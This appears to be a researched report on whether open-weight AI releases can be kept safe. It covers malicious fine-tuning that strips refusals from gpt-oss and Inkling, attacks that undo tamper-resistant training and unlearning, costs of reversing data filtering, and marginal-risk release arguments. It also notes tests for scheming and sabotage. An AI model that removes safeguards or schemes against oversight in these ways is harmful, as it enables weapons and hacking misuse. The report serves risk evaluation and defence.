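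Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to estimate what its release would add to existing open-weight models. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the danger level at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was also below High.

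The researchers used a helpful-only variant of o3 in the biology tests to represent what an attacker might already get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

### What the fine-tuned model could do

The table combines the comparisons by Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

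| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the rival open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on expertise | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
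| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 disappeared when OpenAI tested the final version of gpt-oss for the model card. In those tests, o3 scored highest on the hands-on expertise questions too. Taking the most common answer from several copies of gpt-oss did not raise its scores on multiple-choice questions.

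SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, ran four further sets of questions with OpenAI, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI tested both in follow-up work and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

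Training for hacking achieved much less. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where they had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0 percent without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, while the model card reports that none did.

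The researchers suggest several reasons the training did so little. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in their tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The model did not use its browser in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. It failed mostly because of poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Other methods of drawing out its ability, including supervised training on successful solutions, added no more than four points.

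An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a challenge at least once in *k* attempts with this formula:

*P(k)* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*^α

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. The attempts are fully independent if α is 1, but if α were 0.5, 400 attempts would be equivalent to only 20 independent ones. The researchers fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set.

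They call the estimate naive because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the 12 attempts used for the main scores. If an attacker needs 367 attempts, the protection this offers depends on the target. Someone searching public source code for flaws can make all of those attempts privately, while someone attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before the last attempt.

### How far models have moved since

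These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In 2025, no model in the gpt-oss study could get through even an easy simulated network unaided. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

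Open-weight models have improved too. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 percent at release. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 80.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the two companies may have run the test differently. In biology, SecureBio has since tested a pre-release OpenAI model that scored higher on virology troubleshooting than any other model it had evaluated.

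A developer can reuse OpenAI's method but would have to repeat the experiment on its own model to learn how much the training improves hacking. The training made little difference to gpt-oss, but a model that plans well and handles tools reliably might gain more from specialist practice. It might also gain little if its ordinary training has already taught it most of what the practice would add, which is how Wallace and colleagues explain the gpt-oss result.

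### Where the gpt-oss study could be wrong

The study's errors bias its results in different directions. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and in OpenAI's own tests the rivals also had no browser. The rivals' worst-case scores are therefore too low, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk.

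However, models with equal scores can pose different risks. The researchers acknowledge that one model may be easier to fine-tune or run than another, and they did not measure this. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre processor, more people could run it than could run a larger model with the same ability.

Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and incomplete, and the hacking set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds had only basic browser and terminal tools and didn't let the model delegate subtasks. The researchers also didn't try to teach the model the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, whereas Tse and colleagues want worst-case analysis to cover everything an attacker might do to the weights, including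 merging models and editing the weights directly.

Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and scores on small tests are less precise. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has 52 questions, so a score of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

These uncertainties matter because the margin in biology was thin. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, o3 was itself close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct laboratory procedures. The judgement that gpt-oss was not highly dangerous therefore depended heavily on that one skill. OpenAI ran the training, chose most of the tests and set the threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the evidence and concluded that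 gpt-oss was below the threshold.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the methods and results of its malicious fine-tuning. It did not ask anyone to repeat the fine-tuning, which it said would take too many resources. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial run of the method on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

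METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests only if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. It also left stronger attackers out of scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

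The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. METR alone made 17 and says OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

Several of the changes made the study more informative. OpenAI gave the model more practice at correcting laboratory procedures and added TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions that experts wrote from procedures not available online. It also updated an old virology test and separated the questions the model refused from those it got wrong. Without that separation, evaluators could mistake a leftover refusal for a lack of ability.

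OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations:

- One was to use a stronger scaffold in every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something no other test did.
- The last was to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would show little.

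The decision on ProtocolQA favoured release because ProtocolQA was the only one of the original four tests on which o3 had scored below the experts. But o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below experts on TroubleshootingBench, so OpenAI's case for release no longer depends on ProtocolQA alone.

OpenAI did not resolve METR's main concern, the need for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how OpenAI attacked its model and roughly how well the model did, but not which result would have stopped the release. METR suggests that companies publish their thresholds, or at least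 show them to reviewers before testing begins.

The review was not fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the final paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Outsiders can test a model as well as review the developer's method, even if they cannot afford to train one themselves. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss directly, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes receiving a helpful-only variant of that closed model before launch. A developer of open weights could give several organisations the most dangerous version it has made and let them choose their own tests.

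### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small followed on 30 July. The smaller model had to be tested separately because it scored higher than Inkling on several reasoning and programming benchmarks, and because a compressed copy runs on a single high-end data-centre processor, so more people could run and alter it.

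Thinking Machines Lab began with three sets of internal tests. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. The second covered general misuse in conversation and during tool use. The third paired harmful requests with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Scale AI tested for general misuse. Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme, sabotage its work or recognise that it was being tested.

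Finally, the company ran its weapons and hacking tests on the helpful-only variants and found no uplift beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what those models already posed.

The published figures give little support for that conclusion because they all describe the models in their released form. FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones, and StrongREJECT tests whether it refuses harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both.

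| Test | Form of the model | What Thinking Machines published |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, dangerous requests | As released | Inkling 78.0%, Inkling-Small 71.6% |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | As released | Inkling 95.9%, Inkling-Small 96.9% |
| StrongREJECT | As released | Inkling 98.6%, Inkling-Small 98.4% |
| Internal tests on weapons and hacking | Not specified | Conclusion in words |
| Tests by the four outside organisations | Early access to Inkling | Conclusion in words |
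| Weapons and hacking tests with refusals removed | Helpful-only variants | Conclusion in words |

Thinking Machines Lab itself writes that refusals cannot count as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model, but refusal scores are the only safety figures that readers can check. Inkling scores 78.0 percent on dangerous requests, compared with 36.0 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that advantage disappears once a user removes both models' refusals. The helpful-only variants' scores are the relevant ones for the release decision, and Thinking Machines Lab has not published them.

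A developer has reason to keep the test questions secret, since detailed weapons questions could help an attacker, but the scores are less sensitive. For example, OpenAI showed how gpt-oss compared with experts and rival models on each biology test without revealing any dangerous answers.

Thinking Machines calls its work adversarial fine-tuning, but it describes training the variants only to comply, not to become better at weapons or hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser, so a helpful-only variant with a good browser might still come close to the worst case there. Thinking Machines has not said whether its variants had one. It also has not said whether FAR.AI received a helpful-only variant or only the ordinary model, whose refusals could have hidden some of its abilities.

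The company presents its approach as a framework, not a complete release standard, and promises a more detailed version. It expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier. Inkling was well behind the best closed models, so a brief comparison with other open-weight models may have been enough to show that it was not unusually dangerous. A company releasing the most capable open-weight model yet would have no equally capable open-weight model to compare it with.

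### Making the tests comparable

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab attacked their own models in different ways, and neither reports using its attacks on rivals' models, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of tampering attacks, defences and measurements that developers could run on their own models and on competitors' published weights. The attacks range from hostile fine-tuning to ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident.

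The toolkit measures general ability as well as harmfulness after each attack. This distinguishes a model that has withstood tampering from one that has stopped working, as happened with tamper attack resistance in experiments by Che and colleagues. But the toolkit's standard tests, StrongREJECT and a general knowledge exam, do not measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. For that, a developer still needs specialist tests and training of the kind OpenAI used, which Tse and colleagues regard as necessary before any open-weight release.

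## Can safeguards be built to survive release?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab expected users to remove their models' refusals, so they tested what the models could do without them. A developer could also try to build into the model's weights a safeguard that attackers cannot easily undo. It could make refusals, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge, hard to reverse, or it could keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

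### Making refusals hard to remove

Attackers can undo ordinary safety training in minutes. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating the attack during training. The best-known method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), repeatedly simulates fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how harmful the result would be, and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse harmful requests after such an attack. TAR also penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text, to keep it useful.

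SEAM is designed to make hostile fine-tuning backfire. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction improves its answers to the training examples. SEAM arranges the weights so that moving them to improve harmful answers makes harmless answers worse. An attacker should then end up with a model that is bad at everything.

Unlearning targets knowledge instead of refusals. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous topic or, in a method called circuit breaking, to scramble its internal signals whenever the topic comes up. The knowledge often stays in the weights but is suppressed, which is why Che and colleagues could restore nearly all of it in several of their models.

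Outside teams have usually undone these defences within a few hundred steps of hostile training, where a step is one small update to the weights, even when the inventors reported that the defences withstood thousands. Casper and colleagues cite evidence, including 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, that a safeguard can hold against some kinds of tampering and fail against others, and that results are sensitive to the attacker's training settings. They also point out that several methods train the model against only a narrow class of attacks. An inventor who then tests the model on similar attacks will overestimate how long the safeguard would last.

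Later tests gave the attacker more freedom. *TamperBench* tried up to 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result, excluding altered models that had lost more than 10 percent of their score on a general knowledge test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, including five whose developers had added special defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the same model without TAR.

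The researchers then applied seven defences to three models in their own tests, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much shorter attack that used mostly harmless data. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut one attacked model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could protect a business whose training data accidentally contains a little harmful text. Against the same attack at full strength, models with any of the tuned defences still scored at least 0.82.

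Resisting further training is also not enough if an attacker can get harmful knowledge out of the model without it. The defenses TAR and SEAM leave in place much of what the model learned from its original data, so an attacker may not need to teach it anything. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defenses against simple attacks that involve no training. On one set of harmful requests, the best of these attacks got harmful answers 28 percent of the time from a model with TAR, 73 percent from one with SEAM and 86 percent from one with neither. Kuo and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that lowers the success of such attacks by 10 to 20 percent.

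*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a new method that finds the parts of a model that would change most if the model relearned a forbidden skill, and makes those parts respond only weakly to training. Its protection will depend on whether an attacker can teach the skill through other parts of the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

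The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying mainly how much biology they removed from the training data. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they used a public test of harmless facts that experts had chosen as a stand-in.

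The filter worked in stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological threats.
2. A simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. It flagged about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase.
3. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. That cut the share removed from the final phase to about 5 percent.

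The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did. The main drawback was that the filter discarded harmless text, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Even so, they saw no loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or language ability. On the biology stand-in, the filtered models did no better than chance when questions came without a list of possible answers. With a list, they still did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

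The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly wore away circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

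Filtering does not make a model less willing to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can learn from almost any text. A developer who filters out dangerous biology therefore still needs the model to refuse other harmful requests.

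### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model can use information it never learned if a user puts that information in the prompt or lets the model search the web. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, and an attacker with the weights can do both.

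This was an easy version of the task because each abstract contained the answer. Someone pursuing a weapon would have to find the right sources, notice which ones were wrong and combine them over many steps. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows little biology may also search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, developers who rely on filtering should test the filtered model with a browser, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

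### Why halving the biology data did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The company reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material from the training data, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

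Both findings can be true, because halving the data on a topic leaves most of its facts in place. If a fact appears in *n* documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that every copy disappears is (1/2)ⁿ. With a filter that catches a share *r* of the relevant documents, the chance is *r*ⁿ.

| Documents containing the fact | All copies gone after halving | After a filter that catches 90% | After a filter that catches 99% |
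|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 37% |

Halving the data would therefore remove some rare facts but almost no common ones. This is also why O'Brien and colleagues accepted so many false alarms, since even a filter that misses only one document in ten leaves most widely repeated facts in the data. The calculation is simplified, because a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, and real filters tend to miss the same kinds of text, such as documents in other languages.

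An experiment with much smaller models supports this explanation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) trained models with 800 million parameters and tried to filter out text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one version they labelled only half of the data, so about half of that text stayed in. The filtered models predicted text on these topics as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

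The tests differed too. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a small model had memorised specialist facts. OpenAI tested a much stronger reasoning model, which may work out some answers from general science. OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled, because o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in other ways, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models shared a design and training length.

Halving the biology data barely lowered gpt-oss's scores. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker might therefore gain little by training the model on more of the same data. But this kind of attack would be less useful only because the model had already learned most of what the data could teach it.

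### Does filtering work in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data had a larger effect on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases from them.

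Removing individual words suppressed medical ability far more than removing whole documents. On medical text, the largest model trained with individual words removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. They did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects far from medicine, though removing individual words made them slightly worse at biology.

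Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. They think small models mainly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while large models get more of what they learn about a subject from specialist text and so lose more when a developer removes it.

These models are still tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Roland and colleagues have not checked whether the trend they found continues in frontier models. Casper and colleagues suggest that larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document. A developer may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

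Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported some work on filtering, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that details of their current methods, and of how well those methods work, are not public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering promising for open-weight models but warns that it is expensive at scale, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

Roland and colleagues also offer a cheaper way to produce filtered models. During training, their method steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. The developer can later delete a module, which leaves a model close to one never trained on that subject. A company could train one model, publish a version with modules removed, and give the full version to vetted laboratories.

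In their tests, deleting a module protected against hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. But they fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the missing ability.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Resisting 10,000 steps of training is weaker protection than it sounds, because those steps are cheap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about ten hours on one high-end processor. At $5 an hour, that is about $50. They put the cost of reversing the filter at under $100, provided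 the attacker already has suitable training text.

Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed virus proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering again had more effect on larger models. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in virus proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

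Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recovered almost all of the lost performance. This cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for the largest. The rising cost might become an obstacle for far larger models, but it was trivial at every size they tested. The tests measured general skill with virus proteins, not the ability to design a dangerous virus.

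Most protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can easily find the missing data. Good written material on making a weapon would be much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues report that the dataset and tests they used as a stand-in cost over $200,000 to make. They think good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

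If they are right, filtering raises the cost of the cheapest successful attack from a few dollars to perhaps tens of thousands. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a funded team could. The protection against individuals would last until someone published the collected data or a retrained copy of the model. That person might mean no harm, like the biology start-up in METR's example.

*Deep Ignorance* and the study by Rathi and Radford also disagree on how much more durable filtering is than unlearning. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text to restore medical ability to their largest model after filtering out individual words as they did after using a leading unlearning method. After filtering out whole documents, the approach used in *Deep Ignorance*, they needed only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. The two studies differed in subject, model size and unlearning method,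 so a developer cannot assume that its own filter will be ten times as durable as unlearning.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

A developer can remove from a model's training data papers on how certain viruses spread without making the model worse at law, history or programming. Biologists do lose a useful assistant for part of their work, but they are a small group.

Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires working out what the code does and where that differs from what the programmer intended. A developer could remove hacking manuals and published attacks from the training data, but a model trained on enough ordinary code could still devise many attacks. Removing the code as well would make the model much worse at programming, which is one of its main uses.

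The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied missing facts also matters more for hacking than for biology. A model that never read about a virus needs that information from another source. Someone looking for flaws in public software already has what the model most needs, the program's code, and can put it in the prompt. The model can then test an attack by running the program, whereas testing a biological procedure requires a laboratory.

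Roland and colleagues reduced their models' knowledge of cybersecurity, but they did so by removing research papers, and they tested how well the models predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at breaking into computers. They also warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

Filtering is therefore unlikely to remove much of the hacking risk from an open-weight model that is good at programming. Its developer would have to rely more on limiting the model's overall ability, delaying release until defenders have had time to fix their software, or keeping the weights closed.

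### Which safeguards to rely on

In 2025, researchers on the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team gave their best guesses about how useful each available technique is for open-weight models. They rated two as most important: curating the training data to lower the risk, and auditing models with full access to the weights to measure it.

| Technique | The Institute's view |
|---|---|
| Curating training data | Among the two most important; can resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training |
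| Audits with full access to the weights | Among the two most important; needed to estimate the worst case |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Filters and monitoring tools published with the model | Trivial to switch off, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
| Watermarking models and tracing their origins | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for following a model's spread |
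| Halting downloads after release | Cannot recall existing copies, but can slow their spread |
| Not releasing a high-risk model's weights | A strong defence against many later harms |

The team noted that future research could change its judgement. It had rated data curation highly before the protein experiments, in which several of the Institute's researchers took part. Those experiments weaken the case for relying on filtering alone, especially where the missing data is easy to find, but they give no new reason to prefer tamper-resistant fine-tuning.

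In July 2026, a counter-terrorism specialist proposed that any developer planning to publish frontier weights should first try to remove the model's refusals, including by abliteration, and publish the result. If this worked and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release. The specialist thought a competent team could find out whether a frontier model's refusals were removable in a few weeks, but knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release. OpenAI had come close in 2025, when it reported training gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing.

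If a model still refuses after a few weeks of testing, that is only weak evidence that its safeguards will last, because one of Young's editing methods failed on a model from which another removed almost all refusals. The developer should let outside teams choose their own methods, and publish how much the most successful attempt cost and how much of the model's ability survived. If a subject was filtered out of the training data, testers should also try to teach it back to the model, because removing refusals alone would not show how long the model's ignorance would last.

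## Is it enough that a release adds little to what is already available?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both defended their open-weight releases by arguing that, even without refusals, their models would give an attacker little that existing models did not. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability being available, regardless of what was available before. A release can have a low marginal risk while the absolute risk is high and rising.

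### Where the argument comes from

The fullest early statement is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought that warnings about open models often skipped an essential comparison. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so may a web search. They asked anyone assessing a threat to work through six steps:

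1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of how much risk open models add, considering those defences.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

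Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, the studies did not show that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, and many such models ran on a phone.

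Their answer on software flaws assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers, invest in them, and keep their advantage as models improved. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. By September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had described an open-weight model that could build complete software exploits on its own. An estimate of marginal risk therefore goes out of date quickly, and a developer cannot reuse one from an earlier release.

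### How developers have used it

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. They report that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Reflection followed the same approach with its first open-weight model, published in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's hacking risk as "Limited" relative to comparable open-weight models.

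Thinking Machines Lab reports that outside testers either found no capability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, found that the model's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than theirs. Matching the safeguards of existing models is a low bar, since people have already removed them.

These comparisons mostly concern what the models can do, which covers only part of the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that completing every step of their framework cannot settle a release decision. The framework provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, and cannot make developers and online platforms coordinate.

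### Seven small steps over a line

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability once its refusals are gone, and experts agree that a score above 70 would be unacceptable. A developer has a new model that scores 53. It calls the difference immaterial and publishes the weights. Another developer then compares its own model, which scores 56, with the one that scored 53, and reaches the same conclusion. If this continues, the best score available after *n* releases is:

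*S(n)* = 50 + 3*n*

The score passes 70 when *n* is greater than 20/3, which happens at the seventh release.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Rise over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 68 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 71 | 3 | 21 |

All seven developers report their results honestly, but each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the baseline can only rise.

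A model that passes one comparison can become the baseline for another. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, and Meta later used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for its own programming model. This does not show that Meta's release increased the danger.

Measurement error makes the cumulative increase across releases harder to notice. If two models each answer about half the questions on a test correctly, and their errors are independent, measuring the difference between them to within 3 points takes roughly 2,100 questions. On a small test, each of the seven developers could truthfully report no detectable increase.

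A stricter definition of "immaterial" only slows the cumulative increase. If each release could add 1 point, the 21st would still cross the line. A fixed baseline works better. If developers always compared new models with the original 50 and allowed a total rise of up to 10 points, the third release would pass and the fourth would fail.

The danger line may also move as defences improve. If better defences raised the tolerable score by 1 point per release, models would cross the line at the 11th release instead of the 7th. If they raised it by 3 points per release, models would never cross it. The marginal-risk argument is therefore safest when defences improve as fast as models do, and a developer who relies on it should give evidence that defences are keeping up.

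### Compared with what?

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others suggested two possible baselines, closed models and older technology. The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. The table continues the invented example with the seventh model, which scores 71 without refusals.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent increase | What the comparison leaves out |
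|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 20 | 51 | Models that attackers already have |
| Best earlier open-weight model, as released | 40 | 31 | How easily people remove its refusals |
| Best earlier open-weight model, refusals removed | 68 | 3 | The rise over all the earlier releases |
| Best closed model, refusals removed | 85 | −14 | The difficulty of getting a closed model in this form |

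A developer could pick whichever row suits it, so developers should specify the baseline before running any tests, as Zhang proposes they do for the attacker.

Closed models are an especially awkward baseline. They are usually more capable, so almost any open-weight model looks harmless beside them, but their users have less freedom. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Nobody could have done this for a model running on private hardware. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro support that warning. An open-weight release should be compared with what an attacker can get out of a hosted model before the company stops them.

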